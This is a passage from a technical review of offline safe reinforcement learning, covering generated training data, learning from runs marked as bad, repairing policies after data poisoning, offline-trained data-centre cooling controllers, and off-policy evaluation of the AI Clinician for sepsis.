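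OASIS's advantage in reward is less consistent. In the car-run task, CDT, COptiDICE and the CVAE version all met the limit and earned slightly more than OASIS. In the drone-run task, OASIS met the limit but earned a reward of only 0.13. Some individual policies also broke the limit even though the average cost was within it. Each average covers three training runs, and in the car-circle task the average cost was 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59. If all three policies had met the limit, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.2, so at least one broke it. By the same calculation, at least one policy broke the limit in the drone-run task.

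The comparison also leaves out BC-Safe, the filtered imitation method that met the limit in most DSRL tasks. Tempting datasets still contain a few safe runs, and imitating only those is a repair that would have taken much less work to test.

Yao and colleagues describe OASIS as robust to the number of noise-removal steps. The reward hardly changed between 10, 20 and 40 steps, but the cost in the ball run was 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 times the limit, respectively. All three values are safe, but an engineer couldn't use them to predict the cost at another setting.

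OASIS also claims high data efficiency, because a learner could still find a good policy on the ball-circle task from a generated dataset less than 2 per cent of the full size. The other methods did much worse with random samples of the original log. But the 2 per cent covers only the final learner's data. The generator had already learned from the original log, so the result does not mean that a plant could collect 98 per cent fewer records.

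### What generated records can add

A generator has no access to the plant, so everything it produces comes from the log, random noise and the assumptions built into its networks. It can still be useful, because a log may contain a good start in one run and a good finish in another, but no run with both. If the two runs pass through similar states, a generator can join them. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) notes that most generators keep the connections of the original dataset. Its method generates forwards and backwards from a shared state to link behaviour that the log never connected.

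The inverse dynamics model in OASIS returns an action for any pair of states, even if no action could lead from one to the other. If a generated trajectory showed a boiler cooling by 50 °C in 20 seconds, the model would still supply a valve setting. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that generated trajectories may fit the real dynamics poorly, and filters them in two stages before training. Such a filter helps with obvious errors, but where the log contains little data, a filter learned from it has no more information to draw on than the generator.

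Lucky runs cause a worse problem. In the example of the vehicle and the lorry, a generator asked for a high reward at a cost of 2 would produce only close passes on a clear road. A critic trained on the original log would estimate the cost of a close pass at 4, above the limit of 3. A critic trained only on the generated records would estimate it at 2, and the vehicle would pass closely because the repair had removed the evidence of danger. The problem is smaller in a simulator where the same action nearly always has the same result.

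The proof in *OASIS* does not rule this out. It bounds the amount by which the policy's expected cost can exceed the limit:

excess cost ≤ 2C_max / (1 − γ) · (generation error + action error + imitation error)

C_max is the highest cost of a single step. The generation error measures how far the generated states are from those that the best safe policy would visit. The action error comes from the inverse dynamics model, and the imitation error measures how far the learner departs from the generated data. Under this bound, a policy is nearly safe if it closely copies data that closely resemble safe behaviour. The proof assumes that some request makes the generator produce nearly the right states, but an engineer needs to know whether a given log makes that possible.

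The bound is also useful only when the errors are very small. With γ at 0.99 and C_max at 1, it multiplies the sum of the three errors by 200, while the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100. The errors must therefore add up to less than 0.5 for the bound to be informative, and to 0.005 or less for it to limit the excess to 1. Yao and colleagues list longer training as one limitation of their method, and concede that avoiding every violation remains difficult with imperfect data.

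Generated data have worked better in tasks where only reward matters. *FaST* (2026) describes a generator that produces the state, action, next state and reward in separate stages, which makes it more than 90 times faster than a leading diffusion method. For each generated state, it can draw ten actions and keep the one that a learned value function rates highest. Learners trained on the resulting data beat learners trained on real data in 11 of 12 D4RL settings. But keeping the highest-rated action also favours actions whose value is overestimated, and D4RL has no cost limit, so it doesn't test whether such errors would lead a controller to exceed one.

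### Learning from runs marked as bad

TraC, introduced in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), sorts existing records instead of adding new ones. It selects desirable and undesirable runs, then trains a policy to behave like the first group and unlike the second. Both groups are necessary. Policies trained only to avoid the undesirable runs usually earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs, because examples of what to avoid don't specify what the controller should do instead.

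TraC needs recorded rewards and costs to do its sorting, but many logs have no costs. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran point out that specifying an accurate cost for every step can be difficult, while collecting whole trajectories of risky behaviour is often feasible. Someone can mark a crash or an emergency shutdown as bad without knowing which action caused it.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, learn from a small set of runs marked as bad and a large unmarked set that mixes good and bad behaviour. Training a policy to be as different as possible from the bad runs would be unstable, because the usual measure of difference has no upper limit and the learner can increase it forever. SafeDICE treats the unmarked data as a mixture and subtracts the bad part. If a fraction α of the mixture is bad, the frequency of each combination of state and action in the good part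 is

d_good = (d_unmarked − α · d_bad) / (1 − α)

An invented example with one state and three ways to open a valve shows the calculation for α = 0.3.

| Action | Unmarked runs | Bad runs | Estimated good behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open slowly | 59% | 10% | 80% |
| Open quickly | 26% | 40% | 20% |
| Open abruptly | 15% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody knows α in advance, and finding it by trial would mean running policies on the plant. SafeDICE sets it to the lowest ratio, across all actions, of an action's frequency in the unmarked data to its frequency in the bad data, here 15/50, or 0.3. A larger value would make one of the estimated frequencies negative. The estimate is exact if some action occurs in bad runs and never in good ones. Jang and colleagues prove that if the action that best distinguishes bad behaviour from good is ε times as common in good behaviour as in bad, the estimate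 is wrong by at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 5 per cent for ε = 0.05.

In practice, a classifier trained to tell marked from unmarked records estimates these ratios. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, so SafeDICE may well subtract too little and leave some bad behaviour in. The policy then imitates the unmarked records, giving more weight to those that seem to belong to the good part.

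Jang and colleagues report that SafeDICE learns safer policies than earlier methods without losing reward. In later tests in *DexDICE*, however, SafeDICE met the cost limit on only 18 of 38 tasks, while TraC, which had the true rewards and costs, met it on 30. *DexDICE* attributes SafeDICE's failures to bad examples that covered too little of the unsafe region. SafeDICE cannot subtract a kind of unsafe behaviour that nobody has marked. It also assumes that the unmarked log contains two kinds of behaviour, whereas *OSIL* (2026) addresses logs in which costs vary from run to run.

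In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu infer the constraint itself from recorded rewards and expert behaviour. An expert who repeatedly gives up reward is probably respecting some limit. But a plant operator may have been following a habit, which the method could turn into a safety rule.

### Removing false records from a trained policy

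Recorded data can be corrupted as well as incomplete. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds records of harmful behaviour with labels that make it look good, and an offline learner cannot check them against the real system. In *TrajDeleter* (2024), tampering with 5 per cent of a dataset reduced the average return by 7 to 37 per cent, depending on the task.

Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, try to repair a policy that has already learned from such records. Their method runs 5,000 more training steps using both the clean and the false records. The critics train as normal on the clean records. On the false ones, a penalty lowers the reward critic's estimates and raises the cost critic's estimates to slightly above the limit. The penalty fades once an estimate has passed its target, which keeps the critics from drifting indefinitely. The policy then trains against the corrected critics,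 and the weight on forgetting rises or falls with the amount still to forget. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023), which introduced the idea for online learning, warns that simply reversing the rewards can also damage what the policy should keep.

In states from the false records, one term in the policy's training favours actions whose estimated cost is above the limit. Jiang and colleagues explain that this moves the policy away from the poisoned region. But the critic has just learned to give the poisoned actions a high cost, so the same term could push the policy back towards them. The states are also real, and a controller may reach them again.

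Jiang and colleagues tested four learners on four simulated robot tasks. They used three kinds of attack, each making up 5 or 15 per cent of the data, which gives 24 cases for each learner. The table uses the published results to count the cases in which the cost was no higher than the limit of 10. The last column is for a version of TrajDeleter that Jiang and colleagues adapted to take account of cost.

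| Learner | Poisoned policy | After Safe-RULE | After adapted TrajDeleter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ with multiplier | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| BEAR with multiplier | 4 | 22 | 21 |
| CPQ | 14 | 23 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| All, of 96 | 19 | 65 | 69 |

Safe-RULE reduces the damage from poisoning. In the most extreme case, the cost fell from 520 to 2.3 with little loss of reward. But almost a third of the repaired policies still exceeded the cost limit. Poisoning may not explain all of these failures, since BCQ with a multiplier and COptiDICE also exceeded the limit in most DSRL tasks when trained on clean data.

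Jiang and colleagues conclude that the adapted TrajDeleter performs worse than their method, Safe-RULE. TrajDeleter did slightly better on compliance but worse on reward. With BEAR on the car-circle task, its policies often earned close to zero reward, while Safe-RULE's earned over 300.

Speed is the main argument for repairing a policy instead of training a new one. With CPQ, Safe-RULE took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes, while retraining on clean data took two to five hours. A power station that retrains every few months can wait a few hours. Safe-RULE also relies on an earlier check to identify the false records, which is the harder problem. Once an operator has identified them, they can delete them and retrain from scratch, without worrying that the old policy's behaviour still reflects the false data. A quick repair makes more sense for much larger models, or where a compromised controller can't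 be switched off while a new one trains.

### Curating a real log

Near-violations are the most important records to protect in a plant's log. Routine data cleaning might discard them as outliers, but TraC and SafeDICE both depend on bad examples. Keeping some near-violations out of training would also be sensible, to test whether the cost critic recognises them. Generated records can't be used for this test because they are derived from the same log as the critic.

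If the log keeps the measured pressure and its distance from the limit, rather than only a safe-or-unsafe flag, engineers can recalculate the costs when the limit changes. An interlock that shuts down the equipment also ends the run, so a dangerous run may have a low total cost because it was short. Unless the shutdown has its own cost, OASIS or CDT could treat such a run as an example of safe operation.

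Operator overrides can supply labels with little extra effort. The log should record both the action the controller proposed and the action the equipment carried out, because the next state results from the executed action. A learner that paired the rejected proposal with the good outcome of the correction would learn that the proposal was safe. An override can mark the proposal as undesirable, as in SafeDICE, but it does not show how unsafe the proposal would have been, and operators sometimes reject good proposals.

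Sensor faults can corrupt the cost labels. If a pressure gauge sticks at a normal value, every later step appears to have no cost. Engineers should mark those costs as unknown instead of zero, and comparing the gauge's readings with neighbouring sensors and maintenance reports can help them date the fault. If they keep a record of each sensor's faults and of the data used to train each policy, they can find the affected records and retrain without them.

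After a change of equipment, accurate old records may no longer describe the plant. Zhan and colleagues left out data older than one or two years for this reason, though the discarded years may have included some of the few dangerous episodes. Labelling each record with a date and equipment version would let engineers keep those episodes for study without treating them as current. Off-dynamics generation is a possible compromise between discarding old data and treating it as current, since it learns from two systems that behave differently and keeps the generated trajectories that fit the target system. It would still need data from the new equipment, which would have to run for a while first.

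## Data-centre cooling: an offline-trained policy in a production facility

DeepThermal sent its recommendations to a boiler operator, but in 2024 a policy trained on recorded data directly controlled the cooling in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, the first author of *DeepThermal* and by then at Tsinghua University, describes the system with twelve co-authors in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

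Few learned controllers reach a production facility. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control. In 18, the method was tested only in simulation, and in five it reached physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate, because Ullah and colleagues worked from abstracts and did not classify each study twice.

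### The rooms and their records

The two rooms hold servers for a large video-sharing website. Cooling units along the sides blow cold air into the "cold aisles" between the racks. The servers draw it in and blow warm air out into the "hot aisles", from which it returns to the units. Inside each unit, the air passes over pipes of chilled water from a central plant. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and how far its water valve opens, so it has 22 actions for the 11 units in Room A and 20 for the 10 units in Room B. Every five minutes it reads about 80 values, including temperatures, humidity, the temperature of the incoming water and the power drawn by the servers.

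The cold aisles must stay below 25 °C. The group also set a threshold for the air leaving each unit, on the advice of the site's engineers.

The units normally run under PID controllers, the standard type in industry. A PID controller compares a measured temperature with its target and reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Each controller uses only its own sensors, and operators tend to tune them cautiously.

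The training data came from logs of these controllers, covering 20 months in Room A (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in Room B (about 140,000). DeepThermal had one to two million records. The lack of variety is a bigger problem than the number of records. The PID controllers ran the units as a group and operators rarely changed the target temperatures, so fan speeds and valve openings stayed within a narrow range. If the fans always speed up as the valves open and the aisle cools by 1 °C, the log can't show how much of the cooling came from the fans, and another year of the same operation would not help.

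### Physical structure in place of missing data

The group addressed this by building knowledge of the room into the model. They represented the room as a graph whose nodes are the sensors and cooling units. Edges connect neighbouring sensors, and connect each unit to the sensors near it. The graph gives the model information that a plain neural network would have to learn from the logs, such as that a unit at one end of the room has little effect on a sensor at the other end. Logs in which all the units vary together contain little of this information.

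A network called an encoder turns the readings and settings into a compact description, z_s for the state and z_a for the action. Two further networks then learn how the room changes. The forward model f predicts the change in z_s over the next time step. The reverse model g starts from the later state and predicts the change needed to get back. Training penalises any mismatch between them:

mismatch = ‖f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a)‖²

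Suppose the forward model predicts that a cold aisle at 24.0 °C will cool by 0.4 °C. Given 23.6 °C and the same settings, the reverse model should return +0.4 °C, which makes the mismatch zero. If it returns +0.1 °C, the two predictions are inconsistent.

The group calls this time-reversal symmetry, after the principle that the fundamental laws of physics also hold when time runs backwards. The formula requires only that a step forwards followed by a step backwards lead to the starting point. A room that is cooling down can satisfy this, even though the physical principle does not carry over directly to a server room, where heat flows only from warm air to cold.

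The mismatch is useful beyond the recorded range because the two models have to agree only on the training data. Where records are plentiful, both have learned the same transitions. For an unfamiliar combination of settings they may well disagree, and a large mismatch is then a warning that the model is guessing. Cheng, Zhan and colleagues had introduced the idea in *Look Beneath the Surface* (2023), where they also used it to filter artificial data. They added small random disturbances to encoded states and kept only the copies whose mismatch stayed below a threshold calculated from the real records, much as MORE filters simulated transitions by sensitivity. The published algorithm for the data centre leaves that step out and uses the mismatch to train the policy, which maximises the average of

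λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch(s, π(s))

Here Q is the reward critic, a is the recorded action, and λ sets the weight on reward. The first two terms are those of TD3+BC, the simple method that did comparatively well on NeoRL-2, except that the critic takes the encoded description as input instead of the raw readings. The squared term penalizes the policy equally for running a fan 10 points faster or 10 points slower than the logged speed. The mismatch term can penalize one more than the other if the models' predictions conflict in only one of the two cases. The policy can therefore depart from the recorded actions in directions where the models' predictions remain consistent.

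This protection can fail when both models agree on a wrong prediction, which is possible because they use the same encoder and learned from the same logs. The critic's training objective also lacks the kind of penalty for unfamiliar actions that conservative Q-learning uses.

The group tested the added structure by removing parts of it. On Room B's logs, removing either the graph or the symmetry raised prediction errors, and the increase from removing the graph was larger the further ahead the model predicted. Those logs cover the same narrow range as the training data, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar settings. In a more direct test on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, a policy trained without the symmetry used clearly more energy at both low and high server load. Each testbed result comes from a single six-hour run.

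### A price on heat, and the safeguards around it

The reward at each step is

r = r₀ − β₁ · Σ fan speed³ − β₂ · Σ ln(1 + exp(T − 25)) − β₃ · Σ valve opening − β₄ · Σ ln(1 + exp(T_out − ρ))

T is the reading of a cold-aisle sensor, T_out is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, and ρ is its threshold. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive. The weights β give the four penalties a similar average size in the logs.

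Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, which accounts for much of the possible saving. One fan at full speed and another at half speed together use 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 times one fan's full power. Two fans at 75 per cent speed move about the same amount of air but use 0.84 times one fan's full power, a quarter less. A policy that sets all the units together can find such a balance, which separate PID controllers have no means of doing.

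The temperature penalty is small below the limit and then rises steadily. A sensor at 23 °C contributes 0.13, one at 25 °C contributes 0.69 and one at 27 °C contributes 2.13. But there is no cost limit κ, and no multiplier that would increase the penalty's weight if the aisles got too warm, so in principle the policy could accept a brief violation for a large enough saving. This is ordinary offline learning with a safety penalty in the reward, not a constrained Markov decision process, although Zhan had helped to develop both CPQ and FISOR. The Tsinghua group concedes that penalties may not be enough to ensure safety in unusual conditions, and leaves explicit constraints to future work.

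In operation, safety depended more on caution around the policy:

- Before a policy controlled anything, the group estimated its performance from the logs and inspected the actions it would have taken.
- The data centre's operator at first allowed it to control only four units in each room, then six, then all of them. PID controllers ran the rest.
- Software discarded faulty sensor readings before they reached the policy.
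- Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs.

The averaging prevents sudden jumps but slows the response. If the policy's chosen fan speed rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the commands are 56, 62, 68, 74 and 80, so the full increase arrives 20 minutes after the first step. This delay helps when the policy is wrong, but it is a drawback when the servers suddenly heat up.

The paper doesn't describe a safety filter that checks commands before they reach the equipment, or an automatic return to PID control if an aisle approaches 25 °C. The facility may well have had its own alarms and procedures.

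### What the production tests measured

The group measured the cooling units' electricity use as a percentage of the servers'. The table compares this percentage under the policy with that under the default PID controllers on 5 and 6 May 2024.

| Room | Units under the policy | Period | PID | Policy | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 of 11 | daytime, 7 to 9 May | 4.32–4.42% | 3.62–3.68% | 15–18% |
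| A | 6 of 11 | 23 to 29 September | 4.32% | 3.63% | 16% |
| A | all 11 | 11 to 12 November | 4.32% | 3.40% | 21% |
| B | 4 of 10 | daytime, 7 to 9 May | 6.03–6.04% | 5.16–5.19% | 14% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 23 to 29 September | 6.04% | 5.06% | 16% |
| B | all 10 | 30 October to 1 November | 6.04% | 4.85% | 20% |

Other researchers cite these savings of 14 to 21 per cent, for example Jadhav and Liu (2026) in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. The abstract presents them as savings in the data centre's cooling system, but they cover only the units in the rooms, not the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the cold water. When it controlled every unit, the policy saved about 5 kilowatts (kW) in Room A, where the servers used 578 kW, and about 7 kW in Room B, where they used 620 kW.

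The group estimates that cooling uses 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy. If this facility is typical, the units in the rooms use no more than about a seventh of the cooling energy, and the policy saved at most 2 to 3 per cent of total cooling energy.

Fans that run slower need colder air to remove the same heat, and the policy opened the water valves slightly wider. That could have shifted some of the energy use to the chilled-water plant. To check, the group compared conditions just before and after the policy took over all the units in each room, and found that the water temperature and the speed of the chilled-water pumps stayed about the same. This is some evidence against such a shift, but the group did not report the energy used by the chillers. If the plant also serves many other rooms, a small change in one room would be hard to see in these measurements.

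**Server load.** Dividing by the servers' electricity use corrects for most differences in load, and the group also chose periods with similar loads. The correction makes little difference to the conclusion, because the cooling units' power fell by about 17 per cent in both rooms between 6 May and the tests with all the units, even though the servers were using 3 to 5 per cent more.

The group did not correct for weather. The largest savings come from comparing autumn days with two days in May, and the largest for Room A is based on a single 24-hour run. Weather affects an indoor room mainly through the temperature of the chilled water, so the bias may be small, but the published figures don't show its size. The May tests are more convincing because the policy and the PID controllers ran within days of each other.

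In two longer runs in Room B, each lasting 14 days, the policy controlled four units from 17 June to 1 July, and PID controllers ran the same units from 2 to 16 July. In the hourly data, the policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose. The weather may have been hotter during the PID run, which could account for some of the difference. As with the boiler tests, alternating between the two would have removed that doubt. The before-and-after checks of the water system also help to address it, since the cooling units' share of energy dropped when the policy took over, while server load and water temperature were stable.

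Oddly, four units achieved nearly as much as eleven. In Room A, total cooling power fell by 4.6 kW from 5 to 7 May. If all the units drew equal power and the others did not change, the four under the policy must have halved their consumption. The cube law makes this plausible, because a fan that turns about a fifth slower uses half the power. Such a drop also suggests that the units had been blowing much more air than necessary. Jadhav and Liu found the same kind of waste in the cooling loop of Frontier, an American supercomputer. Its pumps moved 2.9 times the minimum safe flow, and in their model, reducing the flow alone saved 20.4 per cent of the energy. Retuning the PID controllers might therefore have achieved some of the saving in the Chinese rooms, but the group did not try this in production.

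### The temperature record

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the group observed no violation of the 25 °C limit. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than under PID control, so the savings did not come from letting the aisles warm up. Over the 14-day runs, temperatures in the nearest hot aisle clustered around 30 °C instead of splitting into groups near 29 and 31.5 °C. When the load on one rack dropped sharply and then rose again, a unit under the policy adjusted its fan speed, while a neighbouring PID unit kept its own constant.

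Two thousand hours is a short safety record. If violations happened at random at a constant rate, going that long without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every four weeks. For much of that time, PID controllers still ran most of the room and could have compensated for the policy's mistakes. The published comparisons in which the policy controlled every unit total about 79 hours. They include no reported failure of a cooling unit or the water supply, and the logs probably contain few such failures.

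The group could take more risks on the testbed, where they set a stricter limit of 22 °C and compared seven controllers at three levels of load. CCA (an earlier reinforcement learning method for cooling) and conservative Q-learning broke the limit, but the group's policy never did. The paper states that those two methods used less energy than the group's policy, but also that the group's policy was the most efficient at every load. These statements can both be true only if the second compares only methods that stayed within the limit.

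The testbed logs were deliberately more varied than the production logs, which made the task easier for the rival methods, as the group acknowledges. The comparison therefore can't show how those methods would have performed on the narrow data that the group designed its own method to handle.

In another testbed experiment, the group raised the reward's weight on cold-aisle temperature to five and then ten times its normal value. With the normal, fivefold and tenfold weights, the cooling unit used 29.7, 29.4 and 31.0 per cent as much energy as the servers at low load, and 26.9, 27.5 and 26.1 per cent at high load, with no violations. The group takes this as a sign that the reward is robust. It could equally mean that the aisle was never close enough to the limit for the penalty to matter, in which case the experiment provides little evidence of what the policy does when saving energy conflicts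 with staying cool.

### Google's few hours of exploration

Several years earlier, Google had also controlled fan speeds and water flow on a working server floor, but had collected new data for the purpose. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues let each control drift at random for a few hours within a range chosen to be safe. They used the results to fit a linear model, in which every temperature is a weighted sum of recent temperatures and settings. They then planned the settings with this model, using model predictive control.

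Moving fans and valves randomly and independently makes it possible to separate their effects with a few hours of data, which was not possible with the Chinese logs. *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides on the study, reports that the controller was more cost-effective than local PID control and than controllers built on data without exploration. Jadhav and Liu put the cost reduction at 17.9 per cent. This figure can't be ranked against the Tsinghua result because the sites, baselines and measures all differ.

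This approach is probably the cheaper way to begin for an operator who can tolerate a few hours of small, bounded changes. A linear model is also easier for an engineer to inspect than a graph network and an encoder. But it describes a room well only near the conditions in which the data were collected, and the exploration has to happen on live equipment. The Tsinghua approach suits a site whose owner refuses any experiment before seeing a finished controller. The two could also be combined, because a few hours of exploration would add the variety that the logs lack.

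### DCVerse: trying each action in a copy first

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, add the kind of check that the Tsinghua system lacked. DCVerse is built around a digital twin, a simulation of the facility that sensor data keep up to date. The group trains a collection of different policies in the twin. While the plant is running, the design calls for the following cycle:

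1. Update the twin with the latest readings.
2. Collect a proposed action from several policies.
3. Simulate each proposal, and replace any that would break a limit with the nearest action considered safe.
4. Choose the best of the results and, if desired, show it to an expert, who can approve it, change it or fall back on a cautious policy.
5. Send the action to the plant.

The test case is a digital twin of a real data centre, where air entering the servers must stay between 18 and 27 °C and relative humidity between 30 and 60 per cent. Compared with conventional rules, a policy that controlled only the cooling units in the room saved 3.08 per cent, and one that also set the temperature of the chilled water saved 4.09 per cent. Both stayed within the limits. Zhang and colleagues took all these measurements inside the twin and used the live plant only for calibration data, although they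 describe this as validation on a real-world cooling system.

These savings are percentages of the whole cooling system's energy, which is why they look small beside 14 to 21 per cent. On the same basis, the Tsinghua policy's saving is similar, at 2 to 3 per cent if the facility was typical. The better DCVerse policy chose colder water, which made the chillers use more power but reduced fan and pump power by a larger amount. Measurements in the server room alone would have missed the extra chiller power.

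This check depends on how accurate the twin is. The twin's average error for total cooling power was 1.86 per cent, larger than the one-point difference between the two policies, though some of the error would affect both equally. More seriously, the published accuracy figures cover average air temperature, water temperature, cooling load and power, but not the temperature of the air entering the servers, which is the quantity with the limit. A twin could predict the averages well and still miss a hot spot at one rack. Because the policies were trained and evaluated in the same twin, they may also have learned to exploit its errors. Zhang and colleagues call for trials in a range of large working data centres.

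The expert check also has a practical limit, because a person who had to approve a new action every few minutes would soon either delay the actions or stop reading them.

The most recent production claims come from Phaidra, an American company that sells cooling control for AI data centres. In March, Phaidra (2026) announced a method, developed with the operators CoreWeave and Applied Digital, for anticipating heat in liquid-cooled systems. The company claims on its product page, Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent*, that production testing cut temperature spikes from 5 or 6 °C to about 1 °C. Phaidra says it trained its agents in simulation before testing them on working systems, so even if independent tests confirm the results, they will be evidence for training in good simulators rather than for learning from logs.

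## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy that has not been tried

The data centre's operator could let the policy control four cooling units for a few days and take back control if the room got warm. Doctors can't test a policy as freely on critically ill patients. Researchers first have to use the records of patients treated by doctors' own judgement to estimate how those patients would have fared under the new policy. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its weaknesses have been debated more openly for sepsis than for any other disease.

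In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and nobody knows the best balance for a particular patient. Practice varies widely, so hospital records contain many different treatments that a policy might learn from.

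### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, a policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database from a teaching hospital in Boston. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks with 48 variables, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

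The group counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting table. They did this 500 times with different clusterings, kept the version with the best lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 stays from 128 other intensive-care units. They estimated the policy's value on those stays at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients whose doses matched its recommendations had the lowest mortality, which the group took as further support.

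The value of 84.5 is hard to believe when converted to a mortality rate. The AI Clinician discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per block, so over 14 blocks, about the average in the Boston records, a survival is worth roughly 88 points at the start and a death −88. On that scale, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent of these patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 2 per cent, which would mean that adjusting two treatments could have saved almost nine in ten of the patients who died.

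### Importance sampling

The estimate came from a form of importance sampling, which reuses the recorded outcomes but gives each patient a weight:

estimated value = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ

wₙ = product over all decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the outcome of patient n. Each factor in the weight is the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. A course of treatment gets more weight if it is more likely under the new policy than under the doctors', and zero weight if the new policy would never choose it. With enough data and correct probabilities, the weighted average accurately estimates the average outcome under the new policy.

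Suppose 10,000 patients each went through ten decisions, and the doctors chose the new policy's action half the time. The new policy always gives the same treatment in the same state. A patient's record then matches it throughout with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About ten records match, and each has a weight of 1,024, while the other 9,990 have a weight of zero. If nine of the ten matching patients survived, the estimated survival is 9 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 92 per cent. If all ten survived, it is 102 per cent.

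Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Here that gives 90 and 100 per cent, which removes the impossible values but introduces some bias in small samples. One more death among the ten still lowers the estimate by ten points.

They also softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent in total. This keeps every record in the calculation but helps only a little. If the doctors in the example spread their other choices evenly, a record with one disagreement has 1/99 the weight of a full match, so the hundred or so such records together add about as much as one more matching patient.

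Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using the same Boston database and a similar policy. The paper appeared six months before the AI Clinician, and three of the AI Clinician's five authors co-wrote it. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors can disagree. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Any estimate for the learned policy therefore describes a few short stays, however large the database is.

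The doctors' probabilities are estimates. When Komorowski and colleagues recalculated them from 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for 66.4 per cent of the clusterings. For the rest, the choice of clustering was enough to remove the policy's clear advantage.

### Reasons that the records leave out

More patients would reduce the noise but not the bias from confounding, which arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a hundred patients have the same recorded state, but half look worse at the bedside, with cold, mottled skin that nobody enters in the database. Doctors give a high dose to 40 of these 50 patients and to 10 of the other 50. The high dose lowers mortality by 10 percentage points in both groups.

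| Patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look worse | 16 of 40 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Look better | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All, as recorded | 17 of 50 (34%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The learner has access only to the bottom row, where the treatment appears to raise mortality by 8 points. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer because it assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. No statistical test on the records can confirm that assumption, and Gottesman and colleagues conclude that only people who know the disease can judge whether it holds.

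Some learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that doctors had rarely tried. Komorowski and colleagues dealt with one known source of confounding by excluding patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment. In such cases, doctors stop a drug because they expect the patient to die, so the death should not be attributed to stopping it.

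Confounding also undermines the finding that mortality was lowest where doctors and policy agreed. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses and got the same U-shaped curve, lowest at zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones, so the gap mostly reflects the dose given. Mortality may rise for a similar reason among patients who received much less than the policy recommended, since it often recommended large doses for them.

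### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Three months after publication, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Gottesman and colleagues had also found, using weighted importance sampling, that never treating anybody scored best of all the policies they compared.

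Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that when the estimator scores the no-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug and so judges the policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their explanation of the no-drug result is surely right, but it means that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above the doctors. Their second argument is weaker, because the policy's recommendations came from planning in the table of transitions. Importance sampling only scored them afterwards, so a bias in the scoring need not show up in the doses.

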